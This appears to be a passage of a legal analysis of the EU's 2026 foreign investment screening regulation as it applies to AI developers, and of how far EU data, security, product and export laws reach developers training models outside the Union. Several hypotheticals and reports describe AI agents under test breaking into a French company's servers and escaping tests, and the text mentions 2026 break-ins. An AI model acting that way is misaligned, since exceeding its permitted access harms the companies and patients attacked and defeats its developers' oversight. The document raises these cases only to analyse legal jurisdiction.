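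*Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* appeared in the Official Journal on 26 June 2026 and will apply from 17 January 2028. It replaces a 2019 regulation that helped governments exchange information about foreign investments but did not oblige them to screen any. According to Mondaq's *Update to the EU FDI Screening Regulation*, 26 Member States already had screening laws in force, and the last, Cyprus, was due to follow in April 2026. The bigger change is that all Member States will have to cover the same minimum list of sensitive fields, which includes some AI development.

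### National decisions and Commission opinions

The regulation creates no central EU authority or single filing system, as Jones Day's *Foreign Investment Screening in the EU* (2026) points out. Before completing the deal, an investor in a listed field must get approval from the Member State where the target company is established. The national authority has 45 calendar days for an initial review and can then open an in-depth investigation.

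The authority must notify the Commission and the other Member States of some cases in the listed fields, for instance when a foreign government controls the investor. Other Member States may then comment, and the Commission may issue an opinion. The deciding state must give these "due consideration" and explain any disagreement, but it makes the decision. If the authority takes the full 15 days to notify a case and the Commission takes the full 30 days to respond, the opinion arrives on the last day of the initial review.

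If a foreign company bought a Paris developer that stores its model weights in Sweden, France would decide whether to allow the purchase. Sweden could send comments because the weights are there, but it would make its own decision only if the deal also included a Swedish company that Swedish screening law covers.

### Foreign investment and effective participation

A foreign investor is a person who is not a national of any Member State, or an entity organised under the law of a country outside the Union. Under Article 2, a foreign investment is any investment in which such an investor makes capital available to a Union company, aims for lasting and direct links with it, and gains "effective participation" in its management or control. This includes investments made through a subsidiary in the Union, which the 2019 regulation did not cover.

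The regulation sets no percentage for effective participation. Recital 15 includes any investor that can materially affect the company's commercial policy, behaviour or decisions, whether through shares, votes, board seats or contracts, including leverage as a supplier. The regulation does not cover purely financial stakes, bought without any intention of influencing the company. Member States can set their own voting thresholds. They will also have to work out the criteria for indirect holdings, according to Mondaq's *Reform of the EU FDI Screening Regulation*.

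### Which AI developers the regulation covers

Article 4(15)(c) requires advance approval if the target "conducts research in or develops" the AI technologies in Annex I. These are technology or know-how specifically related to AI systems used for either of the following:

- general-purpose AI models as defined in Article 3(63) of the AI Act, or AI systems based on them, "suitable for the development of space or defence application"
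- general-purpose AI models with systemic risk within the meaning of Article 51 of the AI Act, or AI systems based on them.

It is unclear whether the words about space and defence describe the models or only the systems based on them. A&O Shearman's *EU adopts mandatory foreign investment screening overhaul* applies them to both. Even so, the condition is easier to meet than the tests in export law, because "suitable" refers to what a model can do, not what it was designed for. An assistant that writes good engineering code could help develop a satellite or a drone, so a model that is not on the export list may still bring its developer under the screening rules.

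The second group has no such condition, and it is very broad because it refers to systems. Read literally, it covers a ten-person company that builds a customer-service tool on someone else's systemic-risk model, because the tool is an AI system "based on" that model. A foreign buyer of the company would then need approval.

### Whether an unreleased model counts

For the first group, Annex I expressly adopts the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, including its exclusion of models used for research and development before release. The same definition applies indirectly to the second group, because Article 51 classifies only models that are already general-purpose under the Act. A laboratory with a frontier model in training and nothing on sale could therefore argue that it does not develop the technologies in Annex I. If that argument succeeded, the customer-service company would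 need approval for a foreign takeover, but the laboratory would not.

The words "conducts research in or develops" are the best argument against the literal reading, which would exclude unreleased models. For semiconductors and quantum technologies, the same provision also covers companies that produce them, but for AI it mentions only research and development. Developers do most of that work before release, so the literal reading would exclude much of what the provision describes. Annex I also covers "technology or know-how", not just finished models. A laboratory's training methods can be know-how for general-purpose models even if its current model does not yet count as one. Recital 27 justifies requiring approval in advance on the ground that an investment could provide irreversible access to critical technologies, and this risk is the same for unreleased models as for released ones.

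The literal reading is not absurd, because it would still cover companies that improve released models. A court may also not want to broaden a definition that legislators borrowed deliberately, because screening restricts the free movement of capital and investors that fail to file face penalties.

Still, the wording about research and development probably closes the gap for a company that intends to release its model. It works less well for a company that plans to keep its models in-house permanently, because its research may never produce what the AI Act calls a general-purpose model. Timing causes a similar problem for the second group. If a foreign company buys a laboratory before the laboratory's first large training run, no model has yet passed the threshold of 10^25 operations, and the authority would have to rely on the laboratory's plans.

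The regulation may also cover a developer under Article 4(15)(a), which applies to companies that develop items on the EU's export control list. That list may include a model tuned to write intrusion software. Member States can also screen more investments than the regulation requires. The Commission cannot clarify the AI wording by delegated act, because its power to amend the annexes that way does not extend to Annex I. The Commission's first evaluation of the regulation is due by January 2031.

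### Conditions on approval

If the authority concludes that an investment is likely to harm security or public order, it must impose conditions that resolve the problem or, if nothing else is adequate, prohibit the investment. Of the cases that Member States formally screened in 2023, they approved 85% without conditions, attached conditions to 10% and prohibited 1%, according to the Commission's annual report.

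Article 20 gives a list of possible conditions, and several suit an AI developer:

- **Location of the weights:** the authority can require the company to store and process specific data in the Union. Weights are data in the ordinary sense, and the list is not exhaustive, so the authority does not need to settle their legal classification.
- **Access:** it can restrict the buyer's access to sensitive technology. The buyer could then own the developer and receive its profits without its engineers being able to copy the model.
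- **Security:** it can require cybersecurity protocols, which could include the specific standard for weights that NIS2 lacks.
- **Control:** it can change the governance of the company or the investor's voting rights, for example by giving decisions about weights to a committee that the buyer does not appoint.
- **Supply:** it can require the company to keep serving particular customers, such as hospitals that depend on its model.

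Governments have already imposed conditions of this kind on technology companies. In 2022 Italy let the Chinese robot maker Efort increase its stake in Robox, an Italian maker of robot control systems, but prohibited Robox from transferring its technology to Efort. In 2023 Italy limited the influence of the Chinese state company Sinochem over the tyre maker Pirelli, partly to protect tyre sensors that collect data from vehicles. A government could similarly let a foreign company invest in an AI developer but prevent it from obtaining the weights.

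In the transfer case, a condition could stop the Paris developer from copying its weights to its own foreign server, whatever the model can do and whether or not the weights contain personal data. The other laws can rarely do this. The condition could also rule out a licence to the buyer or anyone else.

Conditions are less useful for the training and internal-use cases. Article 19 directs authorities to consider the effects of the investment and facts about the investor, such as whether it is likely to pursue a foreign government's aims or whether its home country can compel it to share information for intelligence purposes. An authority could intervene if the buyer planned to dismiss the security team, but it could not easily use the sale to impose general safety rules, because a developer that lets agents escape from tests was just as dangerous under its previous owner. Article 20 also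 requires the authority to consider whether other EU or national measures would deal with the risk. A French developer with only French shareholders never has to go through the process.

### Which deals escape

The regulation sets only a minimum, so a deal that escapes it may still need approval under national law. Assume that the Paris developer's work falls within Annex I:

| Deal | Approval under the regulation's minimum rules |
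|---|---|
| An American company buys the developer | Required |
| Its shareholders exchange their shares for shares in a new American parent company | Probably required, unless the ownership chain already included an American entity |
| A foreign fund buys 3% and gets no influence | Not required, because this is a financial stake |
| A foreign company opens its own laboratory in Paris | Not required, because Article 4(17) exempts new facilities and companies |
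| A foreign company licenses the weights and hires the staff | Probably not required |
| A foreign cloud company sells the developer computing for cash | Not required |
| The cloud company provides computing in return for shares and a veto over strategy | Probably required |

The financial stake is harmless only if the investor gets nothing except a share of the profits. If its contract also entitles it to a copy of the weights, the investor would obtain the developer's most valuable asset, yet the stake could remain outside the regulation because the definition depends on influence. American screening law avoids this problem by covering some minority investments in sensitive technology companies that give the investor access to non-public technical information.

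The screening regulation has a larger gap for deals that combine a licence with hiring. In March 2024 Microsoft paid the American AI company Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a licence to its models, and hired most of its staff. Germany's competition authority concluded that the arrangement amounted to a merger, but it lacked jurisdiction because Inflection did too little business in Germany. The screening regulation is harder to apply to such a deal than merger law, because it requires the investor to participate in the management or control of the target. After the deal the target still exists, with its old owners and few employees, and the buyer has no say in running it. If the buyer puts the staff into a new French subsidiary, Article 4(17) exempts the subsidiary as a new company. An authority could argue that the licence and the hiring are in substance one takeover, but the regulation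 has no provision for treating them that way. Export law would apply to the licence only if the weights were listed or an end-use control covered them.

Some national laws go further. Germany can review the purchase of a separable part of a business or of all its essential operating resources, and France can review the purchase of a branch of activity. British law covers assets on their own, including intellectual property. In 2022 the British government used that law to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company.

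Recital 15 recognises supplier leverage as a form of participation, but only where there is an investment. A developer that depends on one cloud company for all its chips may have to follow that company's wishes, but a company that sells computing at market prices does not make capital available to the developer, so its leverage is not enough. If the company accepts shares as payment, it does provide capital, and its leverage then counts.

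### How national laws treat AI now

National screening laws apply as they stand until 2028, after which member states may keep or adopt broader rules, according to Paul, Weiss' *The New EU FDI Screening Regulation*. These national laws differ considerably in how they treat AI.

Germany requires notification when a non-EU investor acquires 20% of the votes in a company that makes certain AI products. These are products that can automatically carry out cyberattacks, imitate people to spread disinformation, or analyse communications or biometric data for surveillance that could be used for repression. A frontier model with strong hacking skills seems to fit this category better than the export list. However, the product must also be able to optimise its own algorithms, and a developer could argue that a model whose weights stay fixed after training does not do this.

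France's investment screening covers research on critical technologies, including AI, that is intended for sensitive activities such as defence or cybersecurity. A non-EU investor normally needs approval to take control of an unlisted French company or exceed 25% of its votes. In September the French developer Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of €21 billion including the new money, according to BetaKit's *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (2026). A single non-EU investor providing all of it would have received about 14% of the company. If its votes matched its shares, it would normally have needed French approval only if it also gained control. Under the new regulation, the same investor could have effective participation if it received a board seat and strong contractual rights. France may therefore have to look beyond the percentage, although the regulation also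 lets it set thresholds.

Sweden's 2023 screening law has a lower threshold, 10% of the votes, and includes emerging technologies among its sensitive fields. The Inspectorate of Strategic Products, which also licenses exports, screens the investments.

### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

Cohere's takeover of Aleph Alpha, a German AI company and competitor of the Canadian firm, is the clearest recent test of investment screening. The companies signed the deal in September 2026, and BetaKit reported that it still needed regulatory approvals. Germany can review the deal even if Aleph Alpha falls outside the special AI category, because Cohere is a foreign investor and would gain full control.

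It is less clear whether the regulation's AI wording would cover Aleph Alpha. The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin* describes how the company had turned from building its own large models to helping clients use any developer's models. If those include systemic-risk models, Aleph Alpha might qualify because it builds systems on them. In October it also released a new language model, Kolibri, for public administration and industry, according to dpa-AFX's *Aleph Alpha* (2026). Kolibri would count only if it carried systemic risk, or if it were a general-purpose model suitable for space or defence work. The deal is obviously important politically, but an authority would have to examine these points to decide whether approval was compulsory.

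The German government is seeking influence over Cohere by planning to buy a stake for one euro with extensive special rights, as Knauth (2026) reports in *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation*. Cohere would commit to protecting jobs, research and investment in Germany and to strengthening the country's competitiveness in AI. A screening authority might impose similar conditions, but these serve industrial policy, and the reported commitments do not cover where Cohere keeps its weights or how it protects them.

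A shareholder can also intervene after a deal closes, which is harder for a screening authority. In 2025 the Dutch government became concerned that Nexperia, a chipmaker in the Netherlands, was moving its technology abroad. The Chinese company Wingtech had bought Nexperia before the Netherlands had a general screening law, so the government used a 1952 law to restrict changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property and staff for a year. It suspended the order in November, after China had restricted exports of Nexperia's chips. The new EU screening regulation likewise does not apply to investments in AI developers completed by 17 January 2028.

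### Investment out of the Union

The regulation covers only investment into the Union. Suppose the Paris developer gives a new joint venture in Shenzhen a team of engineers and a licence to its weights in return for 40% of the shares. The investor is European and the target is Chinese, so no authority screens the deal under the regulation, even though the weights could go to a company that the developer does not control.

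In January 2025 the Commission recommended that Member States review their companies' outbound investments in semiconductors, AI and quantum technologies, going back to 2021. It asked for information on acquisitions, joint ventures, new facilities, venture capital and transfers of assets, and for final reports by the end of June 2026. The recommendation is not binding and does not require companies to get approval. It aimed to find out whether such investments create a security risk that existing laws, especially export controls, do not address.

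Since January 2025, the United States has prohibited American investors from financing Chinese developers of the most powerful AI systems, including those trained with more than 10^25 operations. The threshold is 10^24 for systems trained mainly on biological sequence data, because specialised biology models are smaller. The rule targets American money and expertise flowing into Chinese AI, so a European version would cover a joint venture in Shenzhen but not a sale of model weights to the same company.

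## Activity outside the Union

The test cases have so far assumed a developer in Paris and computers in Sweden, but most frontier training happens outside the Union. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting chips that run models as well as those that train them. In May 2025, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appeared to have less computing power than one Amazon-Anthropic cluster in Indiana.

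Suppose, then, that the developer is American, trains its model in Texas and has not released it in Europe. Its staff use the model in Texas, where an agent under test breaks into a French company's servers. The developer later sends the weights to a firm in Singapore. Each of the six laws requires a different link to the Union:

| Law | Required link |
|---|---|
| GDPR | An establishment in the Union, an offer of goods or services to people there, or monitoring of their behaviour there |
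| Dual-Use Regulation | An item leaves the Union's customs territory, or somebody makes it available electronically to people outside |
| NIS2 | The organisation provides services or carries out activities in the Union |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Somebody makes the product available on the Union market |
| Product Liability Directive | Somebody places the product on the Union market or first uses it in the Union |
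| Investment screening | The target is a company established under a Member State's law |

If the developer has no office, customers or computers in Europe, it probably has none of these links. The French victim still has to report the break-in under the GDPR or NIS2 if it meets their conditions. Whether scraping European websites counts as monitoring is the least certain question.

### Establishments and customers under the GDPR

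Article 3(1) of the GDPR covers processing "in the context of the activities of an establishment" in the Union, wherever the processing takes place. In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice applied the same phrase in the earlier directive to a search engine run from the United States. Google's Spanish subsidiary only sold advertising, but that was enough because the advertising paid for the search engine.

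An authority could argue that a Dublin office selling subscriptions to released models pays for the next training run in the same way. The link is weaker for an unreleased model, because the Dublin office sells nothing based on it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR (Article 3)* (2019) apply the test to each processing activity, not to the company as a whole. As Inside Privacy explains, they also state that having an employee in the Union is not enough by itself. The GDPR may therefore cover the developer's chatbot but not its training run in Texas. If researchers in a Paris office choose the training data, the GDPR much more clearly covers the run.

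The GDPR covers a developer with no establishment in the Union if its processing of personal data relates to offering goods or services to people there, even for free. The developer must intend to serve them, so having a website that Europeans can open is not enough. Processing European users' prompts is plainly covered. Training a future model on scraped personal data could relate to an offer if the developer plans to sell the model in Europe, but probably not if it plans to keep the model in-house.

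### Clearview AI and web scraping

The remaining link in Article 3 is monitoring people's behaviour within the Union. Clearview AI, an American company, tested this clause by scraping billions of photographs from the web. Its software converts each face into numbers and stores them in a database, which customers, mainly police forces, search by uploading a picture. Data protection authorities in four EU countries and the United Kingdom acted against it:

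| Authority | Orders | Fines |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2022 | Stop collecting and delete the data | €20 million |
| Greece, 2022 | Stop collecting and delete the data | €20 million |
| France, 2022 | Stop collecting and delete the data | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying |
| Netherlands, 2024 | Four orders to end continuing violations, backed by further penalties | €30.5 million |
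| United Kingdom, 2022 | Stop collecting and delete the data | £7.5 million |

The Dutch authority found that Clearview had no legal basis for processing the data, had ignored two requests for access and had not appointed the EU representative that Article 27 requires, according to the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*. Clearview called the decision "unlawful" and "unenforceable", according to Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*.

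Clearview has not paid the EU fines, according to noyb, whose complaint Reuters covers in *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). The British fine is still in dispute. The Upper Tribunal ruled in October 2025 that the regulator had jurisdiction, and in December it gave Clearview permission to appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

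In *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the Upper Tribunal held that monitoring includes automatically collecting, sorting and storing data with a view to later profiling, even if no human looks at the data. The judges compared this to a security camera, which monitors people from the moment it starts recording. They also held that the monitoring clause covers a company whose processing relates to monitoring by somebody else, such as its customers. But they accepted that merely gathering data about behaviour is probably not enough. The judgment does not bind EU courts, although it interprets the same words.

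An AI developer's web crawler, like Clearview's, collects enormous amounts of information about people, but a developer preparing text for pre-training does not normally sort it by person or collect it to learn about anyone in particular. The EDPB does not treat all online collection as monitoring, and looks for a specific purpose in collecting and reusing data about someone's behaviour, as Mondaq notes. Ordinary scraping for pre-training is therefore probably not monitoring.

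An authority could reply that a finished model can answer questions about named people, so the developer has built something like a searchable database. This argument would be much stronger if the developer had trained the model to predict individuals' behaviour from their posts, or had collected the data for a customer that profiles Europeans. It would not cover the agent that broke into the French company, because copying customer records during an unplanned intrusion is neither an offer of services nor purposeful monitoring.

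The unpaid fines show that collection is a separate problem. Courts in American states can generally enforce foreign money judgments but not foreign fines, so a European authority needs assets within its own reach. Clearview has no establishment in the Union, so the Dutch authority also banned the use of its service in the Netherlands and threatened "hefty fines" for companies that work with it (Fortune (2024)). The authority said it would investigate whether it could hold Clearview's managers personally liable, according to PPC Land. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, where managers could face prison, though this threat matters mainly if they travel to Europe.

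### Security, products and liability

NIS2 covers a foreign cloud provider that offers its services in the Union. Under Article 26, the provider must appoint a representative in a Member State where it offers those services, and that state supervises it. If it does not appoint one, any Member State where it provides services can take legal action against it. This rule does not extend to research organisations, which fall under the jurisdiction of the state where they are established. A laboratory in Texas without European customers or offices is therefore outside NIS2, though it might be regulated if it were in Paris.

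The security duties cover the systems an entity uses for its operations, and the directive does not limit them to systems in the Union. If an American company sells API access directly to Europeans, the duties, read literally, cover its Texas cluster and any unreleased weights stored there, though European inspectors could not enter the building without permission. The company can largely avoid this by selling through an Irish subsidiary, which would then be the regulated entity and would have to consider its parent's security only as it would any other supplier's.

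The Cyber Resilience Act applies regardless of where a company develops its product. An American developer that sells a desktop app in the Union has the same duties as a French one, and any importer must check that the app complies. An online offer counts as making the product available in the Union if it targets users there. The Act does not cover an unreleased model, wherever it is developed.

The Product Liability Directive makes importers liable alongside foreign manufacturers, so people injured by a released product have somebody to sue in Europe. It probably does not help a patient in Lyon whose hospital is attacked by the unreleased agent. The developer first used the agent in Texas, and it would be hard to argue that sending commands to a French server put the agent into service in France.

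The patient could still bring a fault claim under French law, even against a foreign defendant, and French courts can hear claims about damage suffered in France. An American court could enforce a French compensation award if it accepted that the French court had jurisdiction over the developer. An injured person may therefore have a better chance than a European regulator of collecting money in Texas.

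### Exports and American re-export rules

EU export law does not apply when the developer sends weights from Texas to Singapore, because the weights are not sent from the Union's customs territory. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation does cover brokers in the Union who arrange sales between two non-EU countries. By default, they need a licence only if the item is listed and the authority has told them it may be intended for a weapons or military purpose covered by Article 4. If they know of such a purpose, they must notify the authority. A Paris sales team that arranged the Singapore deal for an unlisted model would normally need no licence.

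The regulation also stops applying once an item is abroad. If a Canadian firm lawfully obtains weights from Sweden and sends them to Vietnam, it needs no EU licence for the second transfer. If the first transfer required a licence, the authority could have asked for a statement on the intended use or attached conditions, either of which can restrict resale by contract, but neither makes the Canadian firm apply for permission. In the regulation, "re-export" refers to foreign goods leaving the Union after being brought into it.

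American rules control items of American origin wherever they are, including when a company ships them between two foreign countries. They also cover foreign products with more than, generally, 25% controlled American content, and some products made abroad with American technology.

Since 19 November, BIS's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required licences for exports, re-exports and domestic transfers of advanced chips to some foreign data centres. It covers data centres that sell significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). A Swedish data centre that buys Nvidia chips from a German reseller could therefore need an American licence because of its Chinese customers. The rule also formally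 rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its unenforced entry on model weights.

The EU's approach is narrower partly because of its legal basis. The Dual-Use Regulation belongs to the Union's trade policy, builds on customs law, and relies on national offices that have no powers abroad. European governments have also long objected to the American method. In 1982 the European Community protested when Washington tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. Since 1996 a "blocking statute" has forbidden EU companies to comply with certain American sanctions.

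These reasons are understandable, but a control that ends at the first border suits model weights poorly. A developer could copy an unlisted model to its own server in Canada, usually without an export licence, and license the model to others from there a year later. EU export law would apply to the second transfer only if the developer already intended a prohibited use when it made the first, or if somebody in the Union made the weights available.

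### What an office, customers or a data centre change

Adding a single European link to the American developer's business brings in some of the laws but not others:

| Link | Main effects |
|---|---|
| Customers, but no office | The GDPR covers their data, and every national authority can act because there is no lead authority. NIS2 requires a representative if the service is a cloud service. The product laws cover what the developer sells in the Union. |
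| A sales subsidiary in Dublin | Irish authorities normally take the lead under the GDPR and NIS2. Buying the subsidiary would not normally require screening under the AI category, because it does no AI research or development. |
| A research subsidiary in Paris | The GDPR covers training that it helps to direct. Weights that its staff send out of the Union are exports. With 50 staff, it may be a research organisation under NIS2. A foreign takeover may need French approval. |
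| A rented data centre in Sweden | The operator has its own duties under the GDPR and NIS2. Sending the finished weights home to Texas is an export. |
| Its own data centre in Sweden | The export rule is the same, but the developer now has an establishment, so the GDPR covers training there. |

Renting a data centre does not by itself bring the American developer under the GDPR, because the EDPB does not treat a processor in the Union as the controller's establishment. Sweden would decide on any licence to export the weights. If the American company counts as the exporter, the authority where the weights are located decides. If the contract gives the American company the right to dispose of the weights, Article 2 of the Dual-Use Regulation may instead make the Swedish operator the exporter.

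Investment screening depends on where a company is legally established, not where its computers are. A Gulf fund that bought the Texas company would not need approval under the EU's screening regulation for the American business. But if the company had a research subsidiary in Paris, France might be able to review the indirect change of control and impose conditions on the subsidiary.

An American developer can therefore avoid the application of most European law to its unreleased models while still selling in Europe. It could do all its training, testing and research in the United States, and sell released models through an Irish subsidiary that never holds unreleased weights. This would require little change if its clusters are already there, although it could not have research offices in Europe. An authority might still argue, following *Google Spain*, that the developer's European sales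 and American training are too closely linked to separate. The developer would also still have the AI Act's duties for released models, including those on risks from their development.

A Paris developer has fewer options. If it moved its training run to Texas, NIS2 and investment screening would still apply, as would the GDPR, which covers processing in the context of its Paris activities wherever the computers are. EU export law would not cover the finished weights, because they would be created outside the Union, but sending controlled technology to Texas could be an export. American export law would apply to the weights. From 2028, moving the whole company under a new American parent would probably require investment approval.

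### The leverage of a large European business

A frontier developer may behave differently from Clearview, which had little business in Europe to lose. OpenAI, like Clearview, had no EU establishment in spring 2023, but it quickly changed ChatGPT to restore service in Italy. A company with European subsidiaries, bank accounts and customers also has assets that authorities can seize, and it would lose revenue immediately if they banned its service.

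The leverage this gives depends on the size of the European business. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion faces a maximum GDPR fine of €400 million. If it earns a fifth of its turnover in the Union at a 25% profit margin, its European profit is €500 million a year, so paying the fine is cheaper than leaving for even one year. If it earns only 2% there at the same margin, its European profit is €50 million a year, and the fine equals eight years of that profit. The developer might then prefer to withdraw, particularly since American courts would not enforce the fine.

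A developer's European sales give authorities leverage to enforce existing duties, but do not create new ones. For example, training a model in Texas does not breach the GDPR if the GDPR does not cover that training run, even if the developer has billions in European sales. Authorities can still ask questions, and companies may answer to protect their business, as OpenAI and Anthropic did after the 2026 break-ins.

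Companies can also hold back products in the EU while they continue development elsewhere. In June 2024, Meta postponed the European launch of its AI assistant after the Irish data protection authority asked it to delay training on Europeans' posts. Meta launched the assistant in Europe in March 2025 and began training on those posts that May. The pressure changed when and how Meta used Europeans' data, but Meta kept training models in the United States throughout the delay.
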